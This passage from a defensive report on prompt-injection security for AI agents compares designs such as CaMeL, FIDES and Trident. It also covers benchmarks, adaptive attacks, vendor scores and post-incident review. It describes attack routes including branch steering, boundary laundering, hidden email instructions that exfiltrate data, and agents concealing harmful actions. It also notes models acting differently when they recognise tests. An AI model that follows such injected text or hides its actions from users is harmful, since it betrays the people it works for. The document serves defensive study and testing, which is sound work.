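Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent never leaves a plan made from trusted information. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the invoice is overdue, send a reminder", untrusted data can still determine which branch the agent takes. Researchers call attacks that exploit this "branch steering".

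The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can trick someone into submitting a harmful request, for instance by phishing. They add that an agent can leak a secret through its behaviour, such as how many times it repeats a step, and that a summary may pass a hidden instruction to a human reader. They offer little testing, but these objections follow from the design. They also reasonably complain about upkeep, because every tool needs a policy and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

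CaMeL makes agents less capable, though estimates of the loss differ. *Trident* (November 2026), a paper on a rival design, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications. With GPT-4.1 and no attacks, an unprotected agent completed 82.5% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 42.3%. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a benchmark of 112 professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate on those tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

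The smaller loss probably has several causes. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's data policies, so no policy could block a legitimate call. One of CaMeL's creators, Ilia Shumailov, co-authored their paper, but it does little to promote CaMeL, since its main result is that CaMeL's guarantee fails when several agents work together.

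In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent gets data on job applicants from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three run CaMeL. The coordinator puts the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. Text hidden in the database therefore becomes part of the notification agent's plan, and the applicants' data goes to an outsider as well as the colleague. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

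Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the few attacks that still succeeded against individually protected agents, but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. It maps the program's possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If it finds one, it sends the path to the model, which revises the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

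### FIDES

In FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built around their labels, the planner chooses the next action after each result, as in an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. But if a result has a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also read the variable, but its context then takes on the more restrictive label, which may cause a policy to block later actions.

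Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner fetches the emails as variables, uses the quarantined model to check them for a request, and reads only the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

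A strict policy would block even this, because the yes or no came from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues suggest allowing it, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection. But that exception lets a stranger's email put a false meeting in the calendar, with details the stranger chose.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of protected data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues judged a guarantee against such inferences too restrictive to be practical.

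They measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with labels and policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four areas, protection reduced success from about 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent and to 50% for FIDES. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead under policies grew from 8 points to 16.

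When FIDES enforced its policies, no real attack succeeded. Without them, 21 succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. Hiding text from the planner therefore helps a great deal, but the policy check is still necessary. The test somewhat favored FIDES, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a team protecting a real mailbox has no such list.

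Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was now an experimental, optional part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the announcement's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and text hidden in one report causes it to read a file of secrets. The file's contents are labeled "private", so the tool that posts public comments cannot run unless a person approves.

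The most serious of the limitations Microsoft lists is that a tool counts as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it. That default is a trust-boundary error. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. This would be safer but would block more work until someone adds the labels.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, also has experimental support for labels, but only for some tools on GitHub's own MCP server. Microsoft explains that the server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. That is usually reasonable, but if an employee has pasted an outsider's bug report into a private repository, the server labels that report as trusted too.

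### When content has to steer the agent

The main objection to all these designs is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. The purchasing manager might tell the agent to deal with whatever the supplier needs, and nobody can plan that before opening the email. CaMeL does badly on such requests. In *Trident*'s ReplanInject benchmark, where 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 others, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

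*Trident* sorts requests by how much they let the content an agent reads decide what the agent does. Some leave nothing to the content, such as telling Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late. The other extreme is "Do what Jane's email says", where no policy can always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's. Most useful requests lie in between. In the paper's main example, Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, and the user asks the agent to do what the email requests and pay from the team account. The user's request specifies who the email is from, what it concerns and which account to use, but not what to do.

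Trident divides this work among three models. One writes the rules for the task from the user's request, before any model reads the email. Another reads the email but has no permissions. The third, the planner, chooses the actions but gets information about the email only through questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether it contains an invoice or which of three approved vendors sent it. Ordinary software checks every output. If someone inserts false bank details into the email, the payment fails because the rules accept only an account number from the company's vendor records.

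Each answer uses up part of a budget. A question with n possible answers costs log₂ n bits, so a yes or no costs 1 bit and a choice among three vendors costs about 1.58. A separate budget covers feedback, such as whether a call succeeded. If the budgets are β and σ bits, then with everything else fixed, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

sequences of visible actions. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all. The proof is machine-checked.

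In practice the bound is loose. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. A single bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it. The budgets never ran out in the main experiments, so the protection came from the rules, users' approvals and hiding the text.

The paper compares several designs on the same models. One design, Progent, has a model write permission rules and update them as results arrive. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first with GPT-4.1 and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

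| Design | AgentDojo, no attack | ReplanInject, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.5 / 86.6 | 20.2 / 58.9 |
| CaMeL | 42.3 / 46.4 | 9.8 / 8.8 |
| Progent | 76.3 / 83.5 | 35.4 / 55.7 |
| FIDES | 25.8 / 38.1 | 5.1 / 3.3 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 50.5 / 84.5 | 36.6 / 75.2 |
| Trident with user approvals | 68.0 / 79.4 | 54.2 / 64.4 |

The team that built Trident also wrote ReplanInject, so it probably suits Trident's design. Even so, FIDES with approvals did better than Trident when both used Sonnet 4.5. It did so by letting its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, which left the user's review as the only check. In Trident, an approved call still has to satisfy fixed rules that neither the agent nor the user can change.

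The figures for both designs assume that the user approves every request. Under that assumption, 3.4% to 4.8% of ReplanInject attacks on Trident succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users will fall somewhere in between, and the low detection rates in Li and colleagues' experiment are a reason not to count on a success rate of zero.

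Trident completes only 22% to 41% of tasks under attack when the right actions depend on the content. But its creators reviewed 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed hidden text. In most of the others, a model chose the wrong record or tool, misread the data or stopped early. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Trident's extra model calls also raise the cost of a ReplanInject task from less than $0.05 without protection to between $0.10 and $0.24.

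Other researchers keep the labels but add controlled ways to relax them. *APPA* (2026) criticises systems in which restrictions can only tighten, because one untrusted document can leave an agent stuck for the rest of its task. Its design lets the agent inspect such a document in a separate, confined run, so the main context stays clean. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases restricted data under a policy. Each exception rests on an assumption that a team can write down and review, such as that a single bit of information is harmless.

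The purchasing manager's agent could use a narrow exception of this kind, in which the planner receives only a label showing which of five kinds of request the supplier's email contains. The agent would then answer questions about delivery dates automatically and send the other four kinds of request to the manager.

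## What can testing before release find, and what does it miss?

A team can test an agent's security before release in two ways. In a model test, the team plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads and counts how often the model follows them. In a restriction test, the team assumes the model will follow them and checks whether the surrounding software limits the damage. Most published scores come from model tests.

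A good score on a model test is weak evidence that the system's restrictions work, because other parts of the system enforce them. Suppose the model in the purchasing manager's email agent ignores 99 of every 100 hidden instructions. If the sending tool accepts any address, the one instruction the model follows can still make the agent send a contract to a stranger. Some flaws, such as the forged click in Claude for Chrome, don't depend on the model's judgement.

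### How a benchmark scores a model

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark used for many of the scores for FIDES and Trident. The benchmark tests agents in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace. Each test case pairs a user task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an injection task, such as sending a security code to an outsider. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have written it, for example in the body of an email.

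Afterwards, an ordinary program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent counted the appointments correctly and whether it sent out the code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gave

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

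security cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It has three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it,
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

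The usefulness measures matter because an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. A low rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In AgentDojo's 2024 results, models completed less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models were easier to attack, probably because they were better able to do what the attacker wanted. Those scores are out of date, but low attack success rates are still hard to interpret. AgentDojo therefore also runs injection tasks as if the user had requested them, which shows whether the model could do them at all.

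### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They intended researchers to keep adding attacks to the AgentDojo framework, but many developers have tested their defences only against fixed sets of attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that low attack success rates in testing can be misleading. They took 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence by trying some wording, scoring the result, and using the score to improve the next attempt. Programs carried out some of the attacks, and more than 500 people also took part in an online competition. Against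 most of the defences, over 90% of the attacks succeeded.

Two of the defences are often recommended for agents. One marks parts of the context to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

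The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. Someone who emails the purchasing manager's agent may never see how it responded, which would make it harder to adapt the attack. But if the agent is a commercial product, an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to one company, but it is a good reason to distrust a near-zero score from a fixed test.

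*AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, says a fixed test set measures robustness to a "frozen distribution". It reports how the attacker's success varies with the number of attempts, so readers can see how hard the attacker tried.

Few product teams can run a strong adaptive test themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) explains that most researchers withhold their attack programs because criminals could misuse them. The only reproducible open-source attacker it found had a very low success rate, even against the previous generation of models. The paper's own attacker is a group of AI agents that share notes while searching for wording that works. In November 2026, its strongest versions still succeeded against the most robust models. The attack was less effective when the group used less capable models, so attackers will probably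 improve as models do.

The published results for CaMeL and FIDES also come largely from fixed attacks. Both designs depend less on the model's judgement than a marked-up prompt does, which is a reason to expect them to hold up better. They still need to be tested against attackers who know how they work.

### Developers' scores in 2026

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 (May) come from its later article on browser agents. Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude Fable 5 figure from Anthropic's June card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update. The newest figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported in Chinese in 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

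| Model | Setting | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
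| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI's automated attacker | 2.87% |

OpenAI reports the last result as 97.13% robustness, meaning 2.87% of attacks succeeded. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%, so attacks succeeded 4.20% of the time, up from 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Either the smaller model became somewhat easier to mislead or OpenAI made the test harder. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to train its models, so they may resist it better than they would resist a new attacker.

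Opus 4.6 was almost immune to attack in the coding test but far more vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface, so a team can't judge the risk in one setting from the result in the other. The Opus 4.8 result depends mostly on safeguards outside the model. With those on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. A company that builds its own harness around the same model needs to check which of those safeguards it gets.

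Cards from different developers are hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks on connectors to outside services, and only ones OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI's results also differ greatly between direct and indirect attacks. Only about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but the purchasing manager has more reason to worry about indirect attacks, which arrive in the supplier's emails. TechRepublic points out that none of these percentages is the probability of a breach in a real product.

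Tests by outside companies help, but they have biases. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of Gray Swan's tests, which may not be the same one. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work and replayed each to the model under test from the point where an attacker could have inserted text, which Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, wrote. The report advises caution when comparing models, because a replay can make a model behave oddly when another model took the earlier steps, and because Shade was trained against Claude models.

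### Independent tests

Gray Swan also ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. No model was immune, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

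The rates could be too high for a real agent because the participants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. They could also be too low because the concealment rule excluded attacks that a user might have noticed too late.

Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely succeeded against stronger ones. A team that tests a new model with old attacks collected on weaker models may learn very little.

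Two benchmarks from AI security companies report much worse results than the system cards. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models in 147 business attack scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks even on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor believes no other benchmark had achieved this. Both companies benefit from alarming results, but the benchmarks and the system cards could all be accurate. They use different scenarios, and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds can be far higher than the share of individual attempts that succeed.

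*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. The competition results suggest much the same, since robustness there depended more on the model's family and training. Models in *INFUSE* seldom refused an attack openly, so a user would often have had no warning. Filters built for chatbots also worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's surroundings. The best single defence was firmer instructions to the model, though these affected how well some models did their work. This defence is hard to rely on, because Nasr and colleagues defeated several defences of that general type once the attacker could adapt.

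Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, draws on a study of 14 models and combines adaptive attacks with a method that isolates one variable at a time. Most comparisons change several things at once, and if a model, its harness and its safeguards all change between two tests, nobody can tell which change improved the score. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests whether security comparisons among 13 models hold up when the attack arrives by a different route.

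### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker seldom has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 200 attempts it is about 87%. An attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing, so a 1% success rate is not reassuring for an agent that reads a public mailbox.

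Real attempts are often not independent. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 79% success rate after eight attempts, based on a single-attempt rate of 17.8%, but in Anthropic's test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts an attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in the first scenario and no chance in the second, for an average of about 43%. Whenever difficulty varies like this and nothing else changes, the formula overstates the average. It also hides how dangerous the first scenario is. Attempts can also be related because an attacker sends nearly the same text each time.

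The formula can also give too low a figure if the attacker adapts, because each failure may help them write a better message and make later attempts more likely to succeed. It is safest to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single measurement.

An attack that never succeeds in testing may still succeed after release. If its true success rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So 200 straight failures can't rule out a rate that would matter to a company receiving thousands of emails, and they provide no information about untested attacks.

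### Testing the restrictions without the model

Microsoft advises listing the things a system must never do, and that list is a good starting point for a team's restriction tests. For each item, a tester tries the forbidden action and checks that the attempt fails.

A harness receives the model's requests as structured text, so a tester can write a short program that sends the worst request they can think of, without having to get a model to produce it. Ma and colleagues tested repairs this way.

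For the manager's email agent, some of the tests might be:

| Rule | What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Replies go only to people already in the thread | Request a message to a new address | The sending tool refuses |
| The agent can't delete mail | Delete a message with the agent's credentials, bypassing its tools | The mail server refuses |
| The agent can't change its own permissions | Connect to the harness's control interface from the sandbox | The connection fails |
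| Only the manager can approve a new recipient | Approve one through the channel that sent the request | The harness rejects the approval |

Repetition is less of a problem for these tests. If ordinary code checks the recipient correctly, the hundredth request to a new address fails for the same reason as the first. Flaws that depend on timing, such as the one in Anthropic's memory tool, are exceptions, and tests for them need to control the timing.

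Each test of a forbidden action also needs a matching test of a permitted one. Otherwise, a mail server that is switched off would pass every test in the table. OX Security's two sessions with DeepSeek Harness included a similar control to show that the sandbox was on.

Tests also have to use the settings customers will get. OX used the defaults in both of its sessions, so the result applied to ordinary users, not only to people who had weakened the protection. If an approval step works only when a person is present, as in Claude Code, a team should test automated runs separately. For an agent that uses FIDES, a useful test would add an unlabelled tool, because the system treats such a tool as trusted. Server settings need checking too, because Padilla's audit of live MCP servers found some whose tools required no credential.

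### What restriction tests have found

Adversa AI found ten weak command filters and Pillar found seven ways around the limits on coding tools, both by testing the restrictions directly. A better model would not have fixed any of these flaws.

Anthropic's internal exercise, in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a request to steal credentials, is perhaps the clearest warning against relying on model tests. A benchmark with hidden instructions only in emails and web pages would have missed this case because the employee gave the request directly. Testing whether the credentials could be read from the agent's environment would have covered it, whatever the reason for the request.

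A test of the complete agent can find problems that a model score or a list of forbidden calls would miss. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes work by Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg on agents that can search both internal files and the web. The attack exploited what the model was allowed to see during an ordinary task. A file search and a web search might each pass a separate test, but together they allowed private data to leak.

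Complete tests also need to follow the agent for long enough. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticises benchmarks that grade only the model's next tool call, because they miss a harmful call three steps later, the same harm through a different tool, and damage caused as a side effect. *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, was designed partly in response to tests that examined isolated steps or gave the attacker unrealistic powers. In its end-to-end tests, simple injections written by people still deceived leading models.

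Mikhalev (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evals*, tested six models behind the same boundary and reports that no data left the company. This result shows that the boundary worked if the models often obeyed the attacker, so a team needs to know how often they did. If they never did, the attack didn't reach the boundary, and only a restriction test could show whether it would have held.

A restriction test can also pass when the rule it checks is wrong. A test that Claude Cowork could connect only to approved internet addresses would have passed, even though the agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's account at one of those addresses. The test should have checked that files could go only to the user's account.

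### How long a result stays useful

Test environments differ from real use. A simulated mailbox may contain a few dozen tidy messages, while the manager's has years of forwarded threads and attachments. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that its newer models increasingly do so in alignment tests, and that they sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. If the same happens in security tests, a model could be more suspicious during testing than in ordinary use.

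Updates quickly make test results out of date. Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 within about four months, and one model's scores can't be applied to another. A team that changes models has to repeat the model tests, preferably with new attacks. Restriction tests stay valid longer because they don't involve a model, but a new tool, a broader credential or a changed default can invalidate them. The manager's agent might pass every test on Monday and gain a file-sharing connector on Tuesday, and Monday's tests wouldn't have covered sending a contract through it.

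## How can security review learn from each disclosed flaw?

Tests before release will miss some flaws, and someone will eventually report one. Correcting the faulty line protects only that one place. A team learns more if it also identifies the mistaken assumption behind the flaw and looks for other code that relies on it. It then needs a test that will fail if the assumption returns, because experiments suggest that human reviewers overlook even familiar flaws unless someone tells them to look for security problems.

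### From one flaw to a check for its class

Suppose the purchasing manager's email agent has sent a contract to an address that came from the supplier's email. Developers can do more than block that address if they first write down the assumption that failed, which is that the manager chose the recipient. If the agent can also share files or invite people to meetings, the same assumption may fail there, because those tools may also accept a name from the model.

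Variant analysis is the search for other instances of a known flaw. *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018), from Microsoft's Security Response Center (MSRC), describes it as the step after finding the flaw's root cause. MSRC's analysts write a query that searches the code for patterns similar in meaning to the original flaw. They check the results, pass real problems to the engineers, and store the query to run again from time to time. Microsoft tries to patch all the variants at the same time, because attackers may exploit any that remain.

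Outsiders look for variants too. MSRC's *Additional Fixes in Microsoft Security Bulletins* (2011) describes a variant that was slightly easier to exploit than the originally reported flaw. An outside researcher later reported the same variant, but Microsoft had already fixed it and tested the fix.

A query works best when the assumption leaves a recognisable trace in the code, such as an unchecked value passed to a shell. The assumption about the recipient leaves almost no trace, because a tool that sends mail to whatever address it receives looks normal. The team therefore has to search its map of trust boundaries by hand for other places where the model picks a person.

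*Finding More Zero Days Through Variant Analysis*, from Semgrep, which sells code-analysis software, distinguishes variants from two other ways a flaw can persist: insufficient patches, which leave some way around the repair, and regressions, in which later code changes weaken or remove a working patch. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), a small pilot study of four agent frameworks, warns that neither an advisory nor a failed replay of the original attack shows that a boundary's rule now holds on every path. So the email agent's new test should check the rule that no message goes to an unapproved address, not just the message that exposed the flaw. This matters most for model-dependent flaws, where attempted repairs often stop one version of an attack and miss another.

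Someone also has to be responsible for the boundary. If the sending tool's developer and the harness team each expect the other to check recipients, they may respond to a failing test by arguing over who should fix the flaw instead of fixing it.

In its "variant hunting", Microsoft's cloud security team looks for more than one root cause, and asks how a flaw got past earlier controls and whether the organisation's own incentives encouraged it. The team also asks why an attack failed in one place when it worked in another. In Adversa AI's test of command filters, this would mean finding out what Continue's developers did differently from the other ten teams.

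A team can learn from flaws disclosed in other teams' software as well as its own. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, analysed 688 GitHub repositories and 251 disclosed vulnerabilities in software for training models, running them and coordinating agents. Many of the projects had written their own versions of the same functions, and the same vulnerable patterns recurred across them. It is therefore reasonable for a team to search its own code for similar flaws when an advisory is published about a competitor's agent.

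### What Cline learned from an ignored report

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) is a detailed retrospective from the vendor of a coding agent, one of the ten with weak command filters in Adversa AI's test. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, adding only a step that installed OpenClaw. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

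Cline introduced the flaw on 21 December, when it set up an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone on GitHub could write the text the agent read, and the agent could run shell commands. The agent had few permissions of its own, which would have limited the damage if it had been properly isolated. But it shared temporary storage with the process that publishes new versions of Cline, and that process held the publishing credentials.

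The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January. Cline did nothing about it until Khan went public 39 days later, then removed the agent within half an hour. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that someone else was trying to exploit the flaw on 28 January. The emergency fix was evidently easy, so most of the delay must have come from how Cline handled the report.

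Cline then made a second mistake while replacing its exposed credentials. Staff deleted the wrong access token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. This is a semantic gap of the kind Kim and colleagues describe, because Cline took the empty page to mean that the exposed token had stopped working.

Several of Cline's repairs address a whole class of errors. It removed the AI agents that sorted bug reports, and any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands. The publishing process no longer uses shared storage or long-lived tokens. When staff replace a credential, they must now test the credential itself. Cline was also reviewing its other automation credentials, which amounts to variant analysis, and setting up a process with deadlines for answering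 reports.

A company's account of its own failure may leave things out. This one is fairly credible because the company admits to the ignored report and the wrong token, and the main dates match those in the outside timeline.

### What human reviewers notice

Another developer usually reads a code change before it goes into a product. OWASP has called secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). Two online experiments, neither of which used agent code, show how much the effectiveness of a review depends on what the reviewer is looking for.

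Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The instructions did not mention security. For 80 participants, the code was open to database injection, a well-known attack. The other 66 reviewed code with a less familiar flaw: it accepted a number without checking its range, so a negative value could benefit the user.

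Both flaws come from failing to validate input, but 65% of the first group found theirs and only 21% of the second did. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. After this hint, 13 of the remaining 28 people in the first group found the flaw, but only 7 of 52 in the second did. In the end, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the flaw they had been given.

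Flaws at an agent's trust boundaries are probably closer to the second kind. Most programmers can picture an attack on a database, but fewer can readily picture how a supplier's email could determine who receives a contract. Concrete examples in advisories may therefore help reviewers, although the experiment did not test this.

The second experiment separated the effect of an instruction from that of a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change with two flaws. One flaw wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Each participant received one of four sets of instructions.

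| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54% across the study's two flaws. That is an increase to about four and a half times the original share, a large effect for one extra instruction. Braz and colleagues describe these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

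The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Adding a checklist item is the easiest way to record a lesson from a disclosed flaw, but this result is a good reason to do more than that. For example, an automated test of the email agent's recipient rule runs on every change and doesn't depend on the reviewer's attention.

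Among the reviewers who received no security instruction, three who missed the outdated algorithm said that finding it was not part of their job. One expected a separate security assessment to deal with it.

In both experiments, volunteers recruited online reviewed short Java changes that the researchers had written for the purpose. In the second, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end, so those who finished may have been more diligent than usual. The instruction might also lose its effect if reviewers saw it every day. More importantly for agents, reviewers had everything they needed to spot each flaw on the screen. A trust-boundary error can involve a tool, a model and a permission setting in three different places, so reviewers may do worse on these errors than the figures suggest.

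### When to review again

Cline's release process did not change, but it became vulnerable when someone added an agent to another part of the same project. A rule that called for a new review only when someone altered the release process would have missed this.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest at least five changes that should send a team back to its assumptions.

| Change | Assumption to check again | Case where it failed or would fail |
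|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The existing tools are still safe beside it | A web-page reader and a file converter together leaked private files |
| A new data source | No stranger can write what the agent reads | A calendar entry could make Claude run code through another extension |
| A different default or way of running | The protection is still on | Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without approval in automated runs |
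| A new model | Earlier attack tests still describe its behaviour | Scores for one Claude model do not carry over to the next |
| Automatic approval | A person sees each risky action | A forged click in Claude for Chrome no longer met a prompt |

Few teams could repeat a whole threat model every time their software changes. OpenClaw's repository passed 80,000 commits, or saved changes, between November 2025 and late August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), an average of well over 200 a day. A team that has written down which parts of the system each assumption depends on can recheck only the assumptions a change affects. For instance, turning on automatic approval affects every rule that relies on the manager reading a draft, but not whether the mail server accepts an expired token.

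### Which reports get a hearing

A team can learn only from reports that someone reads and accepts. OpenClaw is the busiest public example. In the post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project's creator, Peter Steinberger, counts 1,309 security advisories filed on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 filed as critical, it published 14 and closed 95.

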